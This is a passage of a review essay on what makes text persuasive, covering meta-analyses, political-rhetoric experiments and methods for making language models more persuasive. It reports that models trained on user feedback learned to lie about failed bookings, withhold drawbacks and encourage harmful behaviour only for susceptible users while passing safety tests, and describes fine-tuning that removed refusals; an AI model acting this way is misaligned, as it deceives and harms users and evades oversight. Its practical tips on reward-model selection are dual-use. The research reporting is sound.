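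Users found the adaptive chatbot less satisfying, less personal and even less adaptive (3.74 against 4.14 on a five-point scale). Trust and rapport did not differ significantly. Brandt and Wang suggest that a chatbot whose style keeps changing seems incoherent. But style matching was no higher on average with the adaptive chatbot, although it declined less over the conversation. The experiment is therefore better evidence against telling a chatbot to keep changing its tone than against style matching itself.

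### Comprehension, liking or neither?

Better comprehension probably explains little of any benefit from echoing a reader's words, because people understand most everyday words whether or not they used them first. Echoing should help comprehension mainly when reader and writer have different names for the same thing, such as when a patient says "water tablets" and a doctor says "diuretics". Better comprehension also can't easily explain why repeating an order earned more than paraphrasing it.

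Liking explains the restaurant results better, but tips show that customers were pleased, not that they changed their minds. The best-controlled experiments on word choice found no gain in liking. Even where copying makes a persuader more likable, under the two-route models this should mostly affect readers who aren't weighing the arguments, as with the likable administrator in Chaiken's first experiment.

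So neither explanation is well supported for written arguments. A direct test would give readers the same argument either in their own words or in synonyms, and measure their opinions before and after. Until someone runs it, the Reddit study gives more reason to tell readers something new than to repeat their own words.

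## Can any one determinant be counted on?

Almost no single determinant can be counted on. The best-studied features of persuasive text help a little on average, but nearly all of them can also make a text less persuasive, and researchers have had little success predicting when. How well a particular argument works seems to depend more on the argument itself than on its type.

### Thirty choices a writer can make

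The broadest evidence comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken, who re-analysed 30 meta-analyses by the same method. Each meta-analysis compared two ways of making a persuasive case, such as with and without humour. Together they covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median of the 30 average effects was an r of 0.10, which is a difference of 3 points on a scale like that of IQ tests, where the standard deviation is 15.

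Here are nine of the 30, with the prediction interval for each (the range in which the effect should fall in the next use):

| Choice | Comparisons | Average r | Prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discussing both sides rather than one | 107 | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Stressing gains rather than losses | 165 | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Using a metaphor | 91 | 0.070 | −0.119 to 0.254 |
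| Making a strong rather than a weak threat appeal | 48 | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
| Using humour | 58 | 0.119 | −0.300 to 0.500 |
| Adding "but you are free to refuse" | 42 | 0.175 | −0.008 to 0.346 |
| Giving strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| Giving more evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Confusing people briefly before the pitch | 14 | 0.287 | 0.225 to 0.347 |

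Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 include zero. Even strong arguments could do worse than weak ones in the next study.

The two exceptions are giving more evidence and a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe. The seller says something odd, such as giving a price in pennies, and immediately adds a reason to buy, such as "it's a bargain". The technique's prediction interval is hardly wider than its confidence interval (0.230 to 0.341), so its effect varied little more across the 14 comparisons than chance would produce. But each comparison had only about 80 people, which makes real variation hard to detect. The result for evidence comes from 31 comparisons and 4,697 people, and is probably more useful to someone writing a text.

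The 30 choices don't include scarcity, social proof, hedges or echoing the reader's words. O'Keefe and Hoeken note that studies with small effects are less likely to reach a meta-analysis, so the averages may also be too high. Most of the studies were too small to detect small effects reliably. A study needs 780 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an r of 0.10, but the median study had 161.

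### How often the better choice does worse

The median limits of the 30 prediction intervals are −0.16 and 0.37. We can use them to estimate how often a typical feature backfires, though this is an illustration and not a result that O'Keefe and Hoeken report. Suppose that the feature's effects follow a normal distribution and that 95 per cent of them fall between these limits:

average = (−0.16 + 0.37) / 2 = 0.105

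standard deviation = (0.37 + 0.16) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.135

P(effect below zero) = P(Z < −0.105 / 0.135) = 0.22

Here Z is a standard normal variable. A writer who always used the generally better version would therefore pick the worse one roughly one time in five. In about 7 per cent of uses, that version would have an advantage of more than 0.30, three times the typical average.

A change of audience may be enough to reverse an effect. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) describes two experiments that used the same pair of messages in favour of spending on childcare. One message told the story of two working parents who struggle to find affordable care, and the other made the case without characters or a plot. Among members of the American public who had opposed the policies, the story raised support more than the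 plain message did. Among state legislators, it lowered their intention to campaign for the policies, apparently because of Republicans who already opposed them. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because supporting a policy and campaigning for it are different outcomes.

Some of the variation may have nothing to do with the feature researchers meant to study. Most experiments use a single pair of messages to represent a whole category. If the funny version of a leaflet contains a bad joke, the result reflects that joke rather than humor in general. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare this to drawing conclusions about men and women from one man and one woman.

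### Specifying the conditions

Each feature may work only under certain conditions, which researchers call moderators, and a writer who knows them could avoid the failures. For example, a writer might want to know how satire affects readers who don't much care about the topic, which combines two moderators.

O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for improvement of this kind and found little:

| Conditions specified | Averages calculated | Median r | Prediction intervals that include zero |
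| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 0.10 | 28 (93%) |
| One | 93 | 0.07 | 90 (97%) |
| Two | 214 | 0.06 | 211 (99%) |

The falling median isn't very informative, because it mixes favourable conditions with unfavourable ones. So O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at the most favourable condition for each feature. The average r there was typically only 0.06 higher than the feature's overall average with one moderator, and 0.07 higher with two. The conditions with the most *consistent* effects had smaller average effects than the features did overall.

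The data on moderators are limited, however. Only 15 of the 30 features had at least ten comparisons under any single condition, and only nine had that many under a pair of conditions. Half of the 214 averages in the last row concern one feature, whether a message describes an identifiable victim, and many of those averages are based on the same studies.

### 336 arguments about British politics

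Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, avoided the problem of relying on a single pair of messages by testing 336 arguments. They chose 12 issues in British politics, such as a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow, and 14 rhetorical elements, such as moral appeals, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives. They wrote one argument for and one against each policy using each element, adapting speeches in parliament where they could.

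In June 2019, the polling company YouGov showed pairs of these arguments to 3,317 people, who said which of the two was more persuasive or that they were about the same. Each person judged pairs on four issues. Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated a strength for every argument from its wins and losses. Leaving ties aside, their model is

log-odds that argument A beats argument B = strength of A − strength of B

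strength = baseline for that side of the issue + average for the element + remainder

The remainder is whatever makes an argument stronger or weaker than others with the same element.

Appeals to expert authority had the highest average persuasiveness, while metaphors and personal attacks were clearly the weakest. Most of the other elements were too close together to rank with confidence. Moral appeals were in the middle. Claims about public opinion, a form of social proof, were probably less persuasive than appeals to authority.

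Arguments with the same element differed from each other much more than the elements differed on average, as Blumenau and Lauderdale stress. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments of all. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways, but among the weakest for extending surveillance powers. Appeals to national greatness worked fairly well against fracking and badly against expanding Heathrow. Metaphors varied less and were mostly weak.

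Blumenau and Lauderdale also tested whether simpler properties of the texts mattered. Longer arguments were somewhat more persuasive. Readability and emotional wording had at most a weak effect, and the researchers' own arguments were as persuasive as the politicians'.

To check that these ratings reflected real changes of opinion, Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment in February 2020 with 6,600 new participants. Everyone read a paragraph for a policy and a paragraph against it. For some, the paragraph in favour used the highest-scoring arguments and the paragraph against used the lowest-scoring ones, and for others it was the reverse. Support for the sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second, and on five other issues the gap was more than 10 points.

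These gaps are large, but they come from changing both sides of the debate at once and from using the extremes of each ranking. A campaigner who can improve only their own side's arguments should expect roughly half the effect.

### Do small and variable effects matter?

One objection to O'Keefe and Hoeken's pessimism is that the moderators they tested were superficial. They could use only those that were easy to code from published reports, and they accept that subtler ones may matter more. For example, whether gains or losses persuade better may depend on how risky a reader thinks the recommended behaviour is, which researchers can't report unless they asked. In *Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Johnson and Sugerman found that the effects of text-based interventions varied widely across 11 groups of participants. They name four characteristics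 that such studies usually don't measure: reasoning ability, accumulated knowledge, attentiveness and experience.

Luttrell and colleagues' work on moral messages shows what a better moderator can do, because they measured how far each reader saw the issue as a moral one. But one success doesn't show that most of the variation is predictable, and this objection will remain speculative until researchers find similar moderators for other features.

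Another reply is that small effects matter when a message reaches many people. An r of 0.10 can mean that 100,000 more people in every million agree. The effects are likely to be far smaller outside experiments. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects an article by Luke Hewitt and colleagues on American political advertisements, gives a conversion factor of about 100 between surveys and real campaigns. An advertisement that moves votes by 1.5 percentage points in a survey would move them by about 0.015 points in a real campaign, or 150 people in a million, which could still decide a very close election.

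Sending the same text to more people doesn't make a feature more reliable, though. If a campaign sends one leaflet to a million people and the feature backfires in that leaflet, it backfires across the whole mailing. A campaign that sends thousands of different texts can expect something close to the feature's average benefit.

Features might also work better in combination. Suppose a writer combines five features like the one in the illustration above, and their effects add up and vary independently. The total advantage would be a d of about 1.05, or an r of about 0.47, and the combined text would do worse than the plain one only about one time in 25. However, O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence that features add up like this. In research on other kinds of intervention, combinations did better than single interventions in some studies, worse in others and equally well in the rest.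 In Blumenau and Lauderdale's second experiment, paragraphs with three arguments were not significantly more persuasive than paragraphs with two.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no average difference between language models and human persuaders, but results varied widely between studies. The model used, the format of the conversation and the topic each explained little of this variation, but together they explained 82 per cent of it. This hints that circumstances matter jointly, though with only 12 estimates, a statistical model with several factors can fit well by chance.

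None of this implies that persuasive messages fail, since both versions of a message may work well.

### A fixed recipe or a prediction for each case

An engineer could build a text-writing system that always adds a story or always tells readers they are free to refuse. For most features, the evidence suggests that a fixed rule like this would make text only slightly more persuasive. A system that could predict which version suits each case would do better, but how much better depends on the feature.

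For the typical feature in the illustration, always using the generally better version gives an average advantage of 0.105 over always using the other one. Choosing the better version in every case would raise this only to about 0.122, because the generally better version is already the right choice four times out of five. For intense language, the average effect is close to zero, so always using the generally better version gains just 0.018. Under the same assumptions, choosing correctly every time would gain about 0.053.

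Predicting which text will persuade is more useful when there are many versions to choose from. Hewitt and colleagues studied 617 advertisements that campaigns tested in 2018 and 2020. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was roughly half their average effect. If those effects follow a normal distribution, the best of ten advertisements would be about 75 per cent more persuasive than the average one. A language model can write ten versions in seconds, so the hard part is telling which is best.

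Features of the text are not much help in predicting how persuasive it will be. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code advertisements for tone, messenger, use of facts and other properties that theorists and campaigners consider important. After the corrections in the *Errata*, the main features together explained between 0 and 39 per cent of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. What worked in one election often didn't work in the next, so a system that had learned from the first could be wrong about the second.

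Testing the texts on people is more promising. Blumenau and Lauderdale's rankings from 2019 predicted which arguments would change other people's opinions eight months later, with a general election in between. The rankings were also similar across many groups of readers. The correlation was 0.88 between men and women and 0.94 between people with and without degrees, but only 0.46 between Conservative and Labour voters. A system could learn a good deal about an argument's strength without knowing much about the individual reader. Elements that worked well in arguments for a policy also tended to work well in arguments against it (a correlation of 0.44), so a system might learn which elements suit which issues.

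*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes language models that promoted sponsored products and adjusted their tactics to each conversation. Customers chose a sponsored product about 21 percentage points more often when the model had hedged more about the alternatives. But this doesn't show that the hedging, or the model's choice of when to hedge, caused the difference, because customers who were easier to persuade may also have said things that prompted more hedging.

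## How can the determinants be built into a language model?

A developer can make a language model more persuasive without knowing which features of its text do the work. Duerr and Gloor imagined a system that adjusts named determinants. With newer methods, a model imitates persuasive texts or learns from people's reactions, and nobody has to name a determinant at all. The four main routes require different things from the people who use them:

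| Route | What people supply | Must someone name the determinant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling and controlling features | Definitions and labelled examples | Yes, every one |
| Instructing the model | A description of a strategy | Usually, but only in general terms |
| Fine-tuning | Persuasive texts to imitate | No |
| Reward models and feedback | Records of how people reacted | No |

### Labelling and controlling features

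Duerr and Gloor suggested that software could identify which determinants a message lacks, and listed tools that measure some of them, such as Coh-Metrix. They did not build a system, and left later researchers to work out how to implement and combine the determinants.

This route has three steps. Researchers first define a set of features and mark them in example texts. They then use these texts to train a classifier, a program that recognizes the features in new text. Finally, they train a text generator on the marked examples, so a user can pick a feature and get a sentence that has it.

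In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. In 300 of the 1,017 conversations, research assistants labelled the persuader's sentences by strategy. The ten strategies included emotional appeals, personal stories and starting with a small request. A classifier trained on these labels chose the right one for 74.8 per cent of sentences, compared with 18.1 per cent for a baseline that always gave the same label. On a measure that gives every label equal weight, it scored only 59.6 per cent. Many of its errors involved personal stories, the rarest strategy, which it sometimes labelled as emotional appeals.

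These labels show which strategies persuaders used, but not which ones worked. Only one strategy, explaining how to donate, was significantly linked to donations, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who already meant to give may have asked how. Also, 88 people agreed to donate during the conversation and then gave nothing, so a system that learned from agreement in the conversation would partly have learned to get promises that people don't keep.

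*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) presents a chatbot that uses Wang and colleagues' strategy labels to control what it writes. Named features can also serve as training targets. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) describes a system trained with rewards for five things: persuasion, emotion, a match between politeness and strategy, coherence, and not repeating itself.

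Language models can now do most of the labelling. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, built a classifier for four strategies: arguing from causes, evidence, emotion and morality. They had language models debate 146 topics, each time either using or avoiding one strategy. Five copies of GPT-4o, each playing a different kind of American, then rated the 11,420 resulting arguments, and the researchers trained the classifier to reproduce those ratings. On new arguments, the best version's ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 with GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.72 with those of human readers, so the classifier predicts GPT-4o's ratings better than it predicts people's.

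Controlling which broad strategies a language model uses seems to work well. Human raters found much more of a strategy in arguments where Ji and colleagues had asked for it than in those where they had ruled it out. Knowing which strategy to ask for is harder. For example, Ji and colleagues' evidence category covers both statistics and anecdotes, which persuade in different circumstances.

In *Persuasive communication systems*, Braca and Dondio (2023) tried to predict which persuasion techniques would work on which people. They asked 1,022 people how much statements about the benefits of higher education influenced them. Each statement used a technique such as flattery, a rhetorical question or social proof. Their programs predicted the answers from people's personality, beliefs and demographics with 53 to 70 per cent accuracy, and were less accurate for authority and social proof than for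 flattery. These self-reports may differ from real changes of opinion.

### Instructing the model

A modern language model can follow a description of a strategy without labelled examples. Bozdag and colleagues note that such models don't need hand-crafted features, which makes them harder to interpret than older systems.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this route along with two kinds of training. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

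Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Five each named one strategy: presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, pointing to what others think, appealing to the participant's moral values, or listening carefully before arguing. A sixth combined rhetorical elements from parliamentary debates, and a seventh described all of these strategies and let the model choose. The last was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best.

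With this approach, a person names the strategy, except in the last instruction, and the model fills in the details. This is convenient for a persuader, but it makes a researcher's results harder to interpret, because a model told to tell stories may also write longer replies, use a warmer tone or give fewer facts. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole instruction, which may change several determinants at once.

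### Fine-tuning on persuasive text

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples, so that it becomes more likely to write similar text. Someone has to decide which examples count as persuasive, but they don't have to say what those examples have in common.

Hackenburg and colleagues took their examples from their first experiment, leaving out conversations with the weakest models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final opinion from the initial opinion, the issue and personal characteristics such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and used 9,270 of these to train two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model (one that anyone can download and modify). The versions had 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

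The fine-tuning raised the models' persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .230). The models did learn from it, since a larger share of their claims was accurate afterwards.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with fine-tuning. They began with a version of the smaller Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

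- In the first stage, it learned from web pages about conspiracy theories, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text.
- In the second, it learned from arguments for various claims, from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had published.
- In the third, it learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had changed readers' opinions more. This is a form of preference optimization.

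They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The model changed opinions more after the second stage than after the first (d = 0.30), but the third stage added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

The second stage apparently used the arguments whether or not they had changed anyone's mind, and only the third used information about which ones had. The model may therefore have improved mainly because it learned to write ordinary arguments after the first stage had taught it to write like a conspiracy website. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test persuasive training without the conspiracy stage, so their experiment doesn't show whether this is the reason. The third stage also reused arguments from the second, which may have left the model little to learn.

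Dalmiere and colleagues asked GPT-4 for persuasive texts that suited each reader, but these texts had no more effect than a neutral text (d = −0.01), which is another reason for caution. This result is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where both short messages and conversations by GPT-4o changed opinions. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study and measured opinions only immediately after reading.

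### Scoring replies with a reward model

A reward model scores replies, in this case by how much they are likely to change the reader's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues made one by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. They cut each conversation off at various points, and the model learned to predict from the part before the cut how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

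In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote several candidate replies at each turn, 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one, with no change to the persuading model itself.

This raised the two open models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It worked about equally well with and without fine-tuning. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

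The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. This is a fair warning, but someone with only a laptop and the small model could not have achieved the same result. A version of GPT-4o scored every candidate reply, and training that version took tens of thousands of conversations with participants whose opinions the researchers had measured.

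Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, some of which were among the most capable models of early 2025. The reward model made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, over a baseline of 9.8.

Researchers didn't specify any determinants for the reward model, but they can search for them afterwards by comparing conversations with and without it. With the reward model, the open models made an average of 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation.

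Developers can also change a model's persuasiveness through post-training, even if that isn't their aim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, points out in *How do AI models persuade?* that this is more than the predicted gain from using 100 times as much computing power in the initial training. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so they can't tell which determinants became stronger.

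### How much selection can add

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a persuader can gain by choosing the best of k replies:

expected gain ≈ accuracy × spread × m(k)

Accuracy is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' true effects. Spread is the standard deviation of those true effects among the candidates. The last term, m(k), is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 draws, it is 1.63.

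Suppose the accuracy is 0.3 and the spread is 3 points. The highest-scoring reply is then 1.63 standard deviations above average in score, but only 0.3 × 1.63 = 0.49 standard deviations above average in true effect. This is a gain of about 1.5 points, compared with 4.9 points for a perfect reward model.

With the same assumptions, the number of candidates matters as follows:

| Candidates (k) | m(k) | Expected gain in points |
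| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.3 |

Going from 12 candidate replies to 100 adds less than a point, whereas doubling the reward model's accuracy doubles the gain. So once a persuader has a dozen candidates, improving the reward model is usually better than generating more.

The formula also suggests why commercial models gained so little. Hackenburg and colleagues think these models' candidate replies may have been more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from. If the spread were 1 point instead of 3, the expected gain from 12 candidates would fall to about 0.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect selection to work better among replies written under different instructions, because those would vary more.

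These figures are only illustrative. The formula assumes that scores and true effects are roughly normally distributed, and it treats a conversation as a single choice. In the experiments, the reward model chose again at every turn, so its gains could have accumulated or overlapped.

Similar arithmetic may explain why fine-tuning on successful conversations did so little. One person's change of opinion is a poor measure of how good a conversation was, because people also change their answers for unrelated reasons. Suppose the conversations' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the observed changes, after adjusting for people's characteristics, have a standard deviation of 15. The correlation between the two is then 3/15, or 0.2. The top quarter of a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected conversations would be better than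 average by only 0.2 × 3 × 1.27, or about 0.8 points, and a model that imitated them perfectly would gain no more than that. A reward model learns from the same noisy data, but it can use the failures as well as the successes.

### Training on users' approval

Selecting among candidate replies can only find ones the model was already likely to write. If developers instead retrain the model on people's reactions, its replies can change much more. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free to collect and show what customers like.

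*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the risks with simulated users. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the Llama model's replies. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked, and repeated the cycle several times.

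Nobody asked for manipulation, but within a few cycles the model was producing it:

- When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- When users in therapy-like conversations wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, it gave it to them.

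The model also learned to treat users differently. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model identified them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. It therefore looked safe in most conversations. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently than before training.

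An obvious objection is that the researchers built the outcome into the simulation by designing users who would reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that their users don't represent people in general and that the setting in which users wanted advice was unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of such users is enough to produce the behaviour. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. That result makes it more credible that training on feedback can teach models to manipulate users, but it doesn't show how often the more extreme behaviour would appear with real users.

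The harmful behaviour is also hard to train away because nobody has named it. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, with little benefit. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

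## Which determinants make today's language models persuasive?

Language models seem to persuade mainly by giving people a lot of information very quickly. When researchers told the models to rely on stories, social norms or moral values, they did no better than with no strategy, and sometimes worse. But nobody has fully separated the effect of the information from the effect of long, fast replies. People may also argue back less when they know they are talking to a machine.

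### Eight instructions compared

The best evidence on strategy comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on British political issues, which compared eight instructions to the model. A conversation moved opinion by 8.34 points when the model was instructed only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points, or 27 per cent more, when it was instructed to present facts and evidence.

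The table compares every instruction with the plain one. The last two columns cover only the third experiment, which used four commercial models.

| Instruction | Difference from plain, all experiments (points) | Difference from plain, third experiment (points) | Fact-checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
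| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Use rhetorical elements from parliamentary debates | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Point to what others think (social norms) | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the participant's moral values (moral reframing) | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing) | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
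| Be as persuasive as possible (plain) | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

Across all the experiments, the first three instructions were clearly more persuasive than the plain one, and moral reframing and deep canvassing were clearly less persuasive. Social norms and stories made no difference on average.

These results compare persuasive conversations with each other, so they don't show that moral reframing or deep canvassing fails. Even when the model was instructed to use deep canvassing, a conversation moved opinion by nearly 7 points. Holding a conversation instead of sending a single message mattered more than most of the instructions did. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.60 points more.

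The psychological strategies may also suit people better than machines. The storytelling instruction called for personal experiences, which a model can only invent. Moral reframing requires knowing the other person's values, and research on mismatched moral frames suggests that a model that guesses wrong may do harm. Deep canvassing devotes much of a short conversation to listening. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to these strategies as current models carry them out.

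The researchers also had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations to check whether the models had followed the instructions. It usually found more of the assigned strategy than of any other, but no human checked its grades.

### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the ranking to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

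The experiments also varied the model, its training and whether it had data about the participant. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all these conditions, and for 75 per cent among commercial models. This fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, in which giving more evidence was one of only two features that seemed to make messages reliably more persuasive.

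However, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction can also change other things about a conversation. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.77, but the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight instructions.

The third experiment gives a further reason for doubt. If every claim were worth 0.30 points, we would expect

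gain over the plain instruction = 0.30 × extra claims

| Instruction | Extra claims | Expected gain | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present facts and evidence | 17.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Use rhetorical elements from debates | 8.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Point to what others think | 7.6 | 2.3 | −0.9 |

The number of claims explains the social norms result least well. Models told to appeal to social norms made nearly three times as many claims as models given the plain instruction, and were slightly less persuasive. A fact-checker can check a claim like "Most people in Britain support this", but it may not give a reader much reason to agree. The content of the claims therefore probably matters as well as their number.

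Participants' reports fit the information account better. Agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" correlated with persuasion even more strongly than the number of claims did. But changing their minds may have led people to say that they learned a lot.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when models had to supply more facts, as the third experiment shows:

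| Model | Instruction | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Facts and evidence | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | All others | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Facts and evidence | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | All others | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | Facts and evidence | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
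| GPT-4.5 | All others | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | Facts and evidence | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | All others | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this works out to roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation with the facts instruction and two with the other instructions. Grok-3 made the most claims and got the most wrong, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is another sign that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims.

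Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that conversations combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average conversation.

To test whether the false claims contribute to persuasion, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary facts instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). This is a weak test, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. The comparison across all conditions provides better evidence. Inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. Inaccuracy is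 therefore probably a by-product of producing so many claims, and persuaders may gain little by asking models for false ones.

That offers readers little protection. In later experiments by the same group, participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

### Models against expert persuaders

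Those later experiments compared models with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 participants chat by text with a model or a person, without telling them which. In the first three of the four experiments, the conversations were about ten British policies, and the researchers told the models to use facts. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

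| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | The models' lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than the models were on average.

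The returning debaters gained only 1.0 point after coaching, which was not significant. The coaching let them practise against the model, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They went on to make 54 per cent more claims. They were 6.0 points behind the models before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it, with each gap measured against the models' results in the same experiment.

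The models normally wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and their lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The match wasn't exact, since the slowed models' conversations still ran for more turns than the debaters' (6.4 against 4.7).

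This is stronger evidence than the comparison of instructions, because the researchers restricted what the models could deliver. But the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together. Two other results suggest that the number of claims mattered. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. And when Hackenburg and colleagues included both claims and words in one statistical model, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

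It is still unclear why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular reader. The length of the list may also be a cue in itself, as with the twenty reasons in Petty and Cacioppo's cigarette advertisement.

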